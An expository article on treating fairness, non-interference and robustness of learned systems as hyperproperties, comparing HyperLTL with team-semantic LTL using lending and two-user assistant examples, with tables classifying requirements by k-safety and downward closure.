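# Fairness, non-interference and robustness of learned systems as hyperproperties, and whether team-semantic temporal logic can check them

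## Runs, traces and requirements that compare them

A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs that a system can produce, rather than on each run by itself. Several properties that people want from learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data, are hyperproperties. Group fairness limits how far a model's decisions may differ between groups of people. Non-interference requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an observer sees. Robustness requires that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. Checking any of these means comparing at least two runs, and sometimes many.

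The usual formal language for requirements on programs is temporal logic, a family of logics for describing how things change over time. Tools called model checkers can automatically test such statements against a description of a system. Standard linear temporal logic evaluates a formula on one run at a time, so it cannot express any of these requirements, which compare runs. Some extensions let a formula refer to several runs by name. Another extension, team semantics, evaluates the formula on a set of runs as a whole.

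Leaks between users of chat assistants show why comparing runs matters. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* reports that in March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see titles from another active user's chat history. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced a similar leak on purpose. They attacked a language-model server while two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves, and both users received a reply beginning "Hello, Alice!" The reply is fine for Alice, and its words alone don't reveal a leak. It is a leak because Bob would have received a different reply if the other user had had a different name.

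### From a learned system to a set of traces

A run is one execution of the system. To reason about runs, we fix a list of yes-or-no facts, called atomic propositions, and record which are true at each step. The resulting sequence of sets of true propositions is the run's trace. Traces are infinite by convention. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), which introduced that term, treats a run that ends as repeating its final state forever.

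The first of two running examples is a lending model with three propositions: q (the applicant is qualified), a (the applicant belongs to a certain group) and y (the model approves the loan). Each application is one run, and everything of interest happens in a single step. The trace {q, a, y} belongs to a qualified member of the group who gets the loan, and {q} to a qualified applicant outside the group who does not. Only eight such traces are possible. Any classifier produces one-step traces, while a policy that steers a robot produces long ones.

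The other example is an assistant that serves two users, Alice and Bob. At each step, i is one bit of Bob's prompt, s is a private bit belonging to Alice, and o is one bit of the reply to Bob. The bit i counts as public because Bob, the observer, already knows it. Real prompts and replies are much longer, but one bit of each is enough for the logic.

A finite transition system, also known as a Kripke structure, describes all of a system's runs. It has finitely many states, one of them initial. Each state has at least one possible successor and a label listing the propositions true there. A trace is the infinite sequence of labels along a path that starts at the initial state and follows transitions forever. Because only one initial state is allowed, the lending model starts in a blank state that leads to up to eight others, and the examples here count steps from the state after it. Even a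 system with two states can have uncountably many traces, if the states have different labels and each can lead to both.

A language model fits this description. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens (word pieces) and a context window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain (a system that moves at random between states) with about T^K states. Each state is a text that fits in the window. Each step appends a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. Their toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. For GPT-3, they estimate that the transition table has about 10^9632 non-zero entries. The system is finite but too large to search exhaustively, so a full check has to work on a much smaller description.

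Converting a Markov chain to a transition system discards the probabilities and keeps only which transitions are possible. The standard output layer of a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. If every such transition counts as possible, any text can follow any prompt, and the set of runs is the same whatever the model learned. To get a useful transition system, one has to make the model deterministic, for instance by always taking the most likely token, or ignore transitions below some probability.

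### One formula on one trace

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic, LTL, to the study of programs in 1977. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with operators that refer to later steps:

- X φ ("next") holds when φ holds at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually") holds when φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds when φ holds now and at every later step.
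- φ U ψ ("until") holds when ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every step before that.

X and U would be enough, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) illustrates LTL with a formula of the form G(a → F b). For the assistant, this becomes G(i → F o), which means that whenever the prompt bit i is on, the reply bit o is on at that step or a later one. On the trace {i}, ∅, {o}, ∅, ∅, …, F o is true at steps 0, 1 and 2 and false from step 3 onwards. The prompt bit is on only at step 0, where F o is true, so the implication holds at every step and the formula is true. If o is removed from step 2, F o is false everywhere, so the implication fails at step 0 and the formula is false. LTL evaluates each trace without reference to any other, and a system satisfies a formula when all its traces do.

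### Trace properties and hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider define a trace property as a set P of infinite traces. They model a system as a set T of traces. The system satisfies P when T ⊆ P, that is, when each of its traces is acceptable. Every LTL formula defines a trace property, namely the set of traces on which it is true. For the lending model, "never approve an unqualified applicant" is the formula G(y → q), which is true on all eight possible traces except {y} and {a, y}.

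A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, which can be thought of as the set of all acceptable systems, and T satisfies it when T ∈ H. Trace properties are a special case, because T ⊆ P exactly when T belongs to the set of all subsets of P. Many hyperproperties are not trace properties. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a limit on the mean response time over all executions, where whether a slow run is tolerable can depend on how fast the others are. Krebs, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous Team Semantics for Temporal Logics*, contrast "the system terminates" with "the system terminates within a bounded time". If a system has, for every number n, a run that stops after exactly n steps, then it has no time limit, even though each of those runs could have come from a system that has one.

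A short argument shows that non-interference is not a trace property. Suppose two systems T₁ and T₂ both satisfy a trace property P. Then T₁ ⊆ P and T₂ ⊆ P, so T₁ ∪ T₂ ⊆ P. A trace property that holds of two systems therefore also holds of their union, the system that can behave like either.

Suppose two assistants have a single run each. On the only run of T₁, every step is {i, s, o}. On the only run of T₂, every step is {i}. Each assistant alone satisfies non-interference, since it has no pair of runs with the same prompts and different replies. In the union, Bob sends the same prompts on both runs, and the reply bit is on exactly when Alice's private bit is on, so Bob can learn the secret from the reply. Non-interference holds of T₁ and of T₂ but fails of T₁ ∪ T₂, so no LTL formula or collection of LTL formulas can state it. The same thing happens with two lenders, one whose only trace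 is {q, a, y} and one whose only trace is {q}. In their union, two equally qualified applicants from different groups get different answers.

A rule forbidding Alice's name in messages to Bob applies to single runs. It may be a useful filter, but it is a different requirement from non-interference. It blocks harmless messages about a friend of Bob's who is also called Alice, and it misses a reply that reveals Alice's secret without using her name. More generally, suppose that a trace property P guaranteed non-interference in every system that satisfies it. P is a set of runs, so it can itself be treated as a system, and that system satisfies P. P would therefore have to be free of interference too, so it could contain at most one sequence of replies for each sequence of prompts. Writing down P would mean settling every reply in advance, which amounts to writing the assistant.

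Removing runs from a system also cannot make it violate a trace property it satisfied, because a subset of a subset of P is still a subset of P, but it can make the system violate some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit on any run. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on it. If only the runs that output the secret are kept, the set does depend on it. Switching a language model from random sampling to always choosing the most likely token also removes runs, so a finding about the sampled model's possible outputs may not hold after the switch.

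### Naming the runs: HyperLTL

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL to express such requirements. A HyperLTL formula starts with quantifiers over the system's traces, ∀π ("for every trace π") or ∃π ("for some trace π"). An LTL formula follows, in which each proposition is labelled with a trace name, so o_π means that o is true on π. Once each name is assigned a trace, evaluation works as in LTL, except that time advances on all the named traces together.

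Virtema, Hofmann and colleagues (2020), in *Linear-time Temporal Logic with Team Semantics*, write non-interference in this way. With the assistant's one public input and one public output, their formula is:

∀π ∀π′. G(i_π ↔ i_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

The formula requires that, for any two runs, if the prompts agree at every step, then the replies agree at every step. *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026) defines non-interference in much the same words. The formula can leave out the private bit s because, if the prompts alone determine the replies, nothing else can influence them. In the merged assistant T₁ ∪ T₂, let π be the run with the secret on and π′ the run with it off. The prompts agree at every step but the replies differ at step 0, so the formula is false.

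The condition on the prompts covers the entire run. If Bob's prompts on two runs first differ at step 100, the replies can differ at step 1 without violating the formula. This doesn't matter if Bob can send any prompt at any time, because a leak at step 1 will also show up in some pair of runs whose prompts never differ. A log of recorded conversations may not contain such a pair, because it includes only what people happened to type. Finkbeiner gives a stricter formula for dependence on inputs, which requires the outputs to agree up to and including the step at which the inputs first differ.

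Randomness is a bigger problem for learned systems. An assistant that tosses a coin for each reply reveals nothing about Alice, yet it violates the formula because two runs with the same prompts can get different replies. One remedy is to treat the random seed as a public input. Another is generalised non-interference, which HyperLTL expresses with the prefix ∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. For any two runs π and π′, the system must have a run π″ that combines the secret inputs of π with the prompts and replies of π′. Bob can then never rule out any value of the secret, but he may still be able to guess it. For example, an assistant that repeats Alice's bit 99% of the time and flips it otherwise passes this test. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of programs built around language models, uses a probabilistic form of non-interference for this reason.

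Whether a system meets such a requirement also depends on what its traces record. Clarkson and colleagues describe a loop that counts a secret number down to zero. Its public outputs are always the same, but anyone who times it learns something about the number. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a leak of this sort in commercial services. Many providers store the work done on a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the reply come faster. The researchers sent a prompt from one account, sent another with the same first 95% from a second account, and compared the response times with those for fresh random prompts. In September and October 2024 they detected such reuse at 8 of 17 providers, and at 7 of those 8 it extended across all users. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results. A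 single response time means very little, but the comparison can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The non-interference formula can be true of a system with this leak if o covers only the text of the reply, but it becomes false if o also includes a proposition for "the reply came quickly".

### What checking costs

Model checking is deciding whether a given finite transition system satisfies a given formula. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, and undecidable otherwise. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with input size. EXPSPACE, a strictly larger class, allows the memory to grow exponentially.

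Model checking for LTL is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and is as hard as any problem there. Clarkson and colleagues proved that it is still decidable for HyperLTL, but its complexity depends on the quantifiers. A formula with only ∀ in front, such as the one for non-interference, can be reduced to ordinary LTL by putting two copies of the system side by side, treating each pair of runs as one run of the combined system, and checking the rest of the formula on that. This doesn't contradict the union argument, because the formula now applies to pairs of runs. According to Finkbeiner, each switch between ∀ and ∃ adds a further exponential to the complexity. Generalised non-interference has one switch, and few requirements of practical interest have many.

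HyperLTL has limits too. It cannot express bounded termination as Krebs and colleagues describe it, which requires all runs to end by one shared deadline. Team semantics can express this with the plain LTL formula F p, where p means "the run has ended". A "team" here is a set of traces, not a group of AI agents.

In temporal logic, "fairness" usually means that a process that keeps requesting its turn must eventually get it. This is close to what Clarkson and Schneider call starvation freedom, the requirement that a system make progress infinitely often, and one can check it on each run separately. Group fairness, by contrast, limits the difference between rates of outcomes, such as the approval rates for applicants inside and outside group a, which one cannot calculate from a single application.

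## What kind of hyperproperty each requirement is

Robustness and group fairness are both hyperproperties, but of different kinds, which affects how they can be checked. Two runs can be enough to prove that a classifier is not robust, but no finite set of loan decisions can prove that a lender violates group fairness, because further decisions could even out the rates.

### Counting and removing runs

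Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if finite prefixes of at most k runs are enough to show any violation. Every system with runs that begin with those prefixes violates the hyperproperty, however those runs continue and whatever other runs it has. A safety property of single runs is the case k = 1.

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, give two examples from credit screening. A rule that people with no income don't get loans is 1-safety, since one approval of such a person breaks it. A rule that an applicant who was refused must still be refused after their income falls is 2-safety, since breaking it takes both a refusal at the higher income and an approval at the lower one. For larger k, Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, which together are enough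 to reconstruct it. The requirement that the system's runs, taken together, never output all k shares is k-safety.

A small k keeps checking feasible, because checking a k-safety requirement takes k copies of the system side by side, just as the non-interference formula takes two. For a system with 1,000 states, two copies have a million combined states and 20 copies have 10^60.

A hyperproperty is downward closed if removing runs from a system that satisfies it never creates a violation. Every k-safety hyperproperty is downward closed. If the smaller system violated it, at most k runs would be enough to show the violation, and the larger system contains those runs too, so it would also violate it. The converse is false, because one version of non-interference is downward closed but not k-safety.

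### Robustness

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, distinguish local from global robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, with tolerance ε, if it gives the same class to every input within distance ε of x:

∀x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Here x is one particular input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and only x′ varies. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain that one run is enough to find a violation because the tester already knows which class x should have. Any nearby input that gets another class is a counterexample by itself, so local robustness is a trace property when the class is known.

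Robustness around an input x stops being a trace property if it requires only that all inputs near x get the same class, whichever class that is. A lender that approves everyone near x meets this requirement, and so does a lender that refuses them all, but the union of their trace sets does not. If two systems satisfy a trace property, their union does too, so this requirement is not a trace property. The difference rarely matters in practice, because a tester can run the model once on x, note the class and check that nearby inputs get the same one.

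Global robustness applies the same condition to every x:

∀x ∀x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Global robustness is a 2-safety property because a violation is a pair of similar inputs with different classes, and neither output has to be wrong on its own. Athavale and colleagues assume a deterministic network, in which each input has exactly one run, so quantifying over inputs is the same as quantifying over runs. A finite list of atomic propositions can't represent real-valued inputs directly, but it can represent them once they are rounded. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes inputs as binary vectors and makes ε a whole number.

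Taken literally, this definition is too strong to be useful. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of 600 or more, and ε is one point. Applicants with scores of 599 and 600 get different answers, so the lender isn't robust. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because 300 must get the same answer as 301, 301 the same as 302, and so on up the scale. Only a model that gives everyone the same answer passes. Boetius and Leue point out that neural networks in general have the same problem.

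Researchers have relaxed the definition in several ways:

- A Lipschitz condition limits how fast the network's numerical scores may change, instead of forbidding any change of class. For each class i, the scores must satisfy |f(x)_i − f(x′)_i| ≤ K_i ‖x − x′‖ for some constant K_i.
- An extra output class means "not robust here". A pair of similar inputs is acceptable if both get the same ordinary class or at least one gets the extra class.
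- Athavale and colleagues use the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. If the confidence at x is above a threshold κ, every input close to x must get the same class as x.

All three compare two runs, so they are also 2-safety properties. A useless model can satisfy either of the last two. A network that always outputs the extra class passes, and so does one whose confidence never exceeds κ, whatever classes it outputs. Accuracy therefore has to be tested separately.

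### Individual fairness

*Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) separates individual fairness, which concerns how a model treats individual inputs, from group fairness, which concerns how it treats a population. The idea of individual fairness comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which requires that people who are similar with respect to the task get similar treatment. For a deterministic classifier, *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) defines this as a condition on pairs of people. Two people are similar if each feature i of one is within δ_i of the same feature of the other, and similar people must get the same class. This is global robustness with a different distance measure, and it is also 2-safety.

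A common special case allows no difference in the ordinary features and any difference in the sensitive ones, such as race or gender. In the lending model, where qualification is the only ordinary feature, it becomes:

∀π ∀π′. (q_π ↔ q_π′) → (y_π ↔ y_π′)

The traces {q, a, y} and {q} together violate it. The same formula expresses non-interference for a single step, with qualification as the public input, group membership as the secret and the decision as the output.

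A model can pass this test and still discriminate through other features. If the application includes a postcode, the test compares only people with the same postcode, so a lender could refuse everyone from the neighbourhoods where most members of group a live. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes the same point about models that ignore protected attributes, since other features often predict them. Dwork and colleagues rely on a better measure of similarity. If the measure counts two equally creditworthy people as similar wherever they live, this lender would fail the test. But somebody has to supply that measure, and Dwork and colleagues regard justifying its availability as one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

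Their original definition also covers classifiers that make random choices. A classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, and for all x and y it must satisfy:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The number d(x, y), between 0 and 1, measures how different the two people are for the task, and D measures how different the distributions are. One choice for D is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over the outcomes a. For approve-or-refuse decisions, this is the difference between the two probabilities of approval.

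A lender can avoid the problem with thresholds by randomizing its decisions. Suppose credit scores run from 0 to 1, d is the difference between two scores, and the lender approves an applicant with score x with probability x. The approval probabilities then differ by exactly as much as the scores do, so the condition holds, even though high scorers are approved much more often than low scorers. A deterministic lender can use only the probabilities 0 and 1, so any two people at a distance below 1 must get the same answer. By the same step-by-step argument as before, everyone must then get the same answer.

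When a classifier is randomised, different decisions for two similar applicants don't prove that it violates individual fairness. If one gets a loan and the other doesn't, both may have had a 50% chance of approval. Individual fairness is therefore 2-safety for such a classifier only if each trace records the probability of approval rather than just the decision.

### Non-interference

The non-interference formula for the assistant has two universal quantifiers, so removing runs only removes pairs to compare, and the requirement is downward closed. Strictly speaking, it isn't 2-safety, because the condition on Bob's prompts covers the whole run. After any finite prefixes in which the replies differ, Bob's prompts can still differ later, and the pair then satisfies the formula. No finite prefixes can therefore show a violation.

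A stricter version that compares the prompts only up to the step where the replies first differ is 2-safety. Observational determinism, a related requirement, compares only the inputs at the start of the run. Finkbeiner writes it as:

∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here l is the public input and o is the output. This requirement is also a 2-safety property, because two runs with the same initial public input and different outputs violate it whatever happens next.

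Even systems that work as intended can fail such requirements. In *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, Ahmadian and Torfah (2026) give the example of a password checker, which violates non-interference because whether it accepts a guess depends on the secret password. A checker that didn't reveal whether a guess was right would be useless, so they propose limiting how much a system reveals. One of their measures is the probability that an attacker's best single guess is right, max_x P(X = x), where X is the secret. Another approach is to list the permitted leaks, which *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, does with an "allowed leakage function" in its version of non-interference.

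### Non-inference

Non-inference asks whether Bob can rule out that the secret was absent. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, credits it to O'Halloran and defines it with an operation called purging, which blanks out everything secret in a trace. A system satisfies non-inference if the purged version of each of its traces is also one of its traces. Finkbeiner gives a HyperLTL version that blanks only the secret inputs. For the assistant, it reads:

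∀π ∃π′. G(¬s_π′ ∧ (i_π ↔ i_π′) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′))

For every run, there must be a run that looks the same to Bob and in which Alice's private bit is always off. An assistant whose replies are random can satisfy this, since the formula requires only that one matching run exist.

McLean considers non-inference too strong in some cases and too weak in others. His version also blanks the outputs that only Alice sees. If a system sends Alice an unprompted notice every morning, it has no run without the notice, so it fails non-inference even if Bob learns nothing. Finkbeiner's formula avoids this problem because it does not require Alice's outputs to be blank.

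Both versions are also too weak to rule out some leaks. Suppose Bob always sends the same prompt, and the reply bit can be on or off when Alice's bit is off but is always off when her bit is on. For every run with Alice's bit on, there is a run with her bit off and the same prompt and reply, so non-inference holds. Yet if Bob sees the reply bit on, he knows Alice's bit is off. Generalised non-interference rules this system out because it requires that, for any two runs, some run has the secret inputs of the first and the prompts and replies of the second.

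Removing runs can break non-inference. Suppose a system has two runs, one with {s, o} at every step and the other with {o} at every step. Bob cannot tell them apart, so the requirement holds. If we remove the second run, the first has no match and the requirement fails. Non-inference is therefore not downward closed and cannot be k-safety for any k. Clarkson and Schneider show the same for generalised non-interference by deleting the combined run.

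This makes both requirements hard to test from outside. However many conversations a tester records, the system may have an unseen run that supplies the missing match, so suspicious transcripts don't prove a violation without some knowledge of which runs are impossible.

### Random sampling

A language model usually draws each token at random. Like the assistant that tosses a coin for each reply, it therefore violates non-interference even if it has never had access to any of Alice's data. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) gives an example of the same problem, in which an editor decides which articles to accept. If the model of the system leaves the editor's choice open, non-interference fails whether or not the editor uses secret information.

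If the random seed, the number from which the sampler derives its random choices, counts as a public input r, the formula becomes:

∀π ∀π′. G((i_π ↔ i_π′) ∧ (r_π ↔ r_π′)) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

This still has two universal quantifiers, and it is also 2-safety if the prompts and seeds have to agree only up to the step where the replies differ. *AgentSecBench* likewise makes the model's randomness an explicit argument of the function that produces the output. Similarly, Christakis and colleagues test a program that lands a simulated spacecraft by having it play from an original starting position and an easier one, using the same seed for both, for each of ten seeds. The program should win at least as often from the easier position. They call this a 20-safety property because a violation involves 20 games.

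If a system passes the test with seeds, and its seeds don't depend on the secret, then the secret doesn't affect the probability of any reply, because each seed leads to the same reply whatever the secret is. But a system can fail even if its replies alone reveal nothing about the secret. Suppose an assistant inverts Alice's private bit if a fair coin lands heads, then sends Bob the result. Bob sees a random bit that tells him nothing about Alice's, but the assistant fails because changing her bit while holding the coin fixed changes the reply. The formula treats the seed as public, and someone who knew how the coin landed could work out Alice's bit from the reply.

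The test can also need many seeds. If Alice's data raises the probability of one token from 30% to 31%, we can only be sure that at least 1% of seeds will give a different token.

Non-inference and generalised non-interference compare which outputs are possible, so randomness alone doesn't violate them. But an ordinary language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so every reply is possible whatever the secret is, and both requirements always hold. They can fail only if the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, because then the secret can affect which replies are possible.

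Probabilistic non-interference avoids this by comparing probabilities. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, if two initial states look the same to the observer, every sequence of public events must be equally likely from both. This is a hyperproperty only if the traces include transition probabilities. Showing a violation requires all the runs that contribute to some probability. Their number is not fixed in advance, and it may be infinite if there are infinitely many states. *PACE (2026)*, a study of language-model agents that use tools, uses probabilistic non-interference as a standard for comparison but doesn't claim to achieve it. It argues that inspecting a tool's code or description cannot reveal how an agent will behave in every context.

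### Group fairness

Hardt and colleagues define demographic parity, which others call statistical parity, as the requirement that a decision be independent of a protected attribute. For a yes-or-no decision Ŷ and an attribute A with two values, this means:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

In the lending model, applicants inside and outside group a must have the same approval rate. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) allows the two rates to differ by up to a tolerance ε.

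Hardt and colleagues propose a different requirement, equalised odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome Y:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = v) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = v), for v = 0 and v = 1

If Y means being qualified, qualified applicants must have the same approval rate in both groups, and so must unqualified applicants. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that drops the condition on unqualified applicants.

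A lender can satisfy one of these definitions and violate another. Suppose half of one group and a quarter of the other are qualified, and it approves exactly the qualified applicants. The approval rates are 50% and 25%, so demographic parity fails. Equalised odds holds, because in both groups all qualified applicants and no unqualified ones get loans. Demographic parity permits a lender to approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

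The lender that approves exactly the qualified applicants also satisfies the individual fairness formula, so individual fairness doesn't guarantee parity. Dwork and colleagues show that their version guarantees approximate parity only when the two groups are close under the similarity measure.

Removing runs can destroy parity. Suppose a lender can produce all eight traces of the lending model, each counted once. The traces for group a are {a}, {q, a}, {a, y} and {q, a, y}, and those outside the group are ∅, {q}, {y} and {q, y}. Half of each set are approvals, so parity holds. If only {q, a, y} and {q} remain, the approval rates are 1 and 0, and parity fails. Equalised odds also holds for all eight traces but fails for these two, because both applicants are qualified and only the one in group a is approved.

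Neither requirement is downward closed, so neither is k-safety for any k. Adding runs can also repair any violation. Given any finite set of loan decisions, we can add an otherwise identical application with the opposite result for each decision that lacks one. Half of the applications in each group then end in approval, and the same is true among the qualified and among the unqualified. Clarkson and Schneider make a similar argument about mean response time, where adding a run with many quick responses can always lower the mean.

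An audit can still give strong evidence of unequal rates, for example if a lender refuses 1,000 applicants from one group and approves 1,000 from the other. But that evidence depends on the sample resembling the lender's other decisions, and a set of possible traces doesn't include how often each one occurs.

Parity becomes k-safety if the population is fixed. Suppose an auditor has a list of n test applicants and each trace identifies its applicant. Parity then requires that, for any n runs with one for each person on the list, the approval rates are within ε of each other. This requirement has n universal quantifiers, is an n-safety property and is downward closed. The spacecraft test counts wins over a fixed list of games in the same way. However, the result covers only the people on the list.

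The classification also depends on what counts as a run. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats a whole sequence of decisions as one trace and uses counters to track how many people from each group have appeared and how many of them were successful. A single trace is then enough to calculate each group's success rate, so a limit on the difference between the rates at the end of a fixed period is a trace property. Parity over all runs is a different requirement, because it allows an imbalance in one sequence to offset the opposite imbalance in another.

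In the table below, each loan application is a separate run, and k runs are always enough to show a violation.

| Requirement | Quantifiers | k | Downward closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness, known class | ∀ | 1 | Yes |
| Global robustness | ∀∀ | 2 | Yes |
| Individual fairness, deterministic model | ∀∀ | 2 | Yes |
| Non-interference, inputs compared up to the differing output | ∀∀ | 2 | Yes |
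| Non-interference, inputs compared over the whole run | ∀∀ | None | Yes |
| Non-inference | ∀∃ | None | No |
| Generalised non-interference | ∀∀∃ | None | No |
| Demographic parity and equalised odds | Compare rates | None | No |
| Demographic parity on a fixed list of n applicants | ∀, n times | n | Yes |

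## How team semantics evaluates a formula on a set of runs

HyperLTL compares traces by naming them, whereas team semantics evaluates an ordinary LTL formula on a whole set of traces, called a team. Each formula therefore defines a set of teams, which is a hyperproperty.

### From dependence logic to temporal logic

In Jaakko Hintikka's independence-friendly logic, a formula can require us to choose a value for one variable without knowing the value of another. A single assignment of values to variables can't show whether the choice depended on the hidden value. In 1997 Wilfrid Hodges solved this problem by evaluating formulas on sets of assignments. Jouko Väänänen's *Dependence Logic* (2007) adopted the method, named the sets "teams" and added atomic formulas for "the value of x determines the value of y". A team resembles a database table in which each variable is a column and each assignment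 is a row. Checking whether postcodes determine cities, for example, requires comparing rows that share a postcode.

Logicians then adapted the idea to modal logic and to CTL, a temporal logic of branching futures. In *Team Semantics for the Specification and Verification of Hyperproperties*, Krebs, Meier and colleagues (2017) extended it to LTL, creating TeamLTL. They defined a synchronous version, in which time advances in step on all traces, and an asynchronous version, in which time advances independently on each trace. Here, "TeamLTL" alone means the synchronous version.

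### The truth clauses

Let T be a team, and let T[k,∞) be the team that remains after we cut the first k steps off every trace in T. Negation (¬) may stand only in front of a proposition, and i → φ abbreviates ¬i ∨ φ. The clauses are:

- p holds of T when p is true at the first step of every trace in T.
- ¬p holds of T when p is false at the first step of every trace in T.
- φ ∧ ψ holds of T when both φ and ψ hold of T.
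- φ ∨ ψ holds of T when T is the union of two teams, one satisfying φ and the other satisfying ψ. The two may overlap, and either may be empty.
- X φ holds of T when φ holds of T[1,∞).
- F φ holds of T when φ holds of T[k,∞) for some k.
- G φ holds of T when φ holds of T[k,∞) for every k.
- φ U ψ holds of T when, for some k, ψ holds of T[k,∞) and φ holds of T[j,∞) for every j < k.

The full definition also includes an operator R ("release"), because we can't define it by negating U. The formula φ R ψ holds of T when, for every k, either ψ holds of T[k,∞) or φ holds of T[j,∞) for some j < k.

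The "or" of team semantics is called a splitjunction because it splits the team. The other clauses look like those of LTL, except that F and U use the same number k for every trace.

Take two conversations with the assistant from the running example. In both, Bob's prompt bit i is on at step 0 only. The reply bit o comes on at step 1 in t and at step 2 in u:

t = {i}, {o}, ∅, ∅, …

u = {i}, ∅, {o}, ∅, …

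| Formula | t alone | u alone | Team {t, u} |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | True | True | True |
| X o | True | False | False |
| X ¬o | False | True | False |
| X (o ∨ ¬o) | True | True | True |
| i U ¬i | True | True | True |
| F o | True | True | False |
| F o ∨ F o | True | True | True |
| G(i → F o) | True | True | False |

At step 1 the reply bit is on in t and off in u, so the team satisfies neither o nor ¬o. It satisfies the splitjunction o ∨ ¬o, because we can split it into {t}, which satisfies o, and {u}, which satisfies ¬o. The formula i U ¬i holds with k = 1, because the prompt bit is on in both runs at step 0 and off in both at step 1.

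F o fails because no single step has the bit on in both replies. F o ∨ F o succeeds because k = 1 works for the part {t} and k = 2 works for the part {u}. In TeamLTL, φ ∨ φ is true of a team exactly when the team is the union of two teams that satisfy φ. This can be a weaker requirement than φ, whereas in LTL the two formulas are equivalent.

The last row is the formula used earlier to illustrate LTL, written out as G(¬i ∨ F o). At step 0 both prompt bits are on, so only the empty team can satisfy ¬i. (The empty team satisfies every TeamLTL formula, including p ∧ ¬p.) The whole team must therefore satisfy F o, and it doesn't. Unlike in LTL, the formula requires runs with a prompt at the same step to have a reply step in common.

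When p means "the run has ended", F p is the bounded termination formula mentioned earlier. Two runs that both end satisfy it, since the later ending time serves as a deadline for both. If every run ends, only an infinite set of runs can violate the formula, such as a set with one run ending after exactly n steps for each n. That set also violates the weaker formula F p ∨ F p, because however it is split in two, at least one part contains infinitely many of the runs and so has no common deadline.

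A finite transition system can't have exactly those runs. If it has N states and some run goes N steps without ending, that run has visited a state twice, so another run can repeat the loop forever. So if all runs of a finite system end, they end within N steps. For such systems, F p requires more than it does in LTL only when p can become false again, as the reply bit does.

### Operators for whole teams and single traces

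Researchers usually add operators to this core. Virtema and colleagues study four of them:

- Boolean disjunction: φ ⊘ ψ holds of T when φ holds of T or ψ holds of T.
- Boolean negation: ∼φ holds of T when φ doesn't hold of T.
- The subteam quantifier: A φ holds of T when φ holds of every subset of T.
- The single-trace quantifier: Å φ holds of T when φ holds of each trace in T taken alone.

For the lending model, y ∨ ¬y is true of any set of decisions, since we can put the approvals in one part and the refusals in the other. By contrast, y ⊘ ¬y is true only if the lender approved everyone or refused everyone.

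The two negations differ in a similar way. ¬y means the lender refused everyone, while ∼y means only that it didn't approve everyone, so it refused at least one applicant. ∼¬y means it approved at least one applicant. If the team consists of the approved applicant {q, a, y} and the refused applicant {q}, then y and ¬y are both false, and ∼y and ∼¬y are both true.

Boolean negation can define the other three operators. For instance, φ ⊘ ψ is equivalent to ∼(∼φ ∧ ∼ψ). The formula A φ is equivalent to ∼(⊤ ∨ ∼φ), where ⊤ is a formula true of every team, because ⊤ ∨ ∼φ holds exactly when some subset of the team fails φ. However, unrestricted use of ∼ makes model checking undecidable.

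When the language includes ∼, whether a team satisfies a formula can also depend on whether the two parts of a split may overlap. Let ⊥ be p ∧ ¬p, which only the empty team satisfies, so that ∼⊥ means "the team is not empty". A team with one trace satisfies ∼⊥ ∨ ∼⊥ if that trace can go into both parts, but not if the parts must be disjoint. Gutsfeld, Ohrem and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Team Semantics Revisited*, explain that overlapping parts suit teams that are sets, while disjoint parts suit multisets, which count repeated traces.

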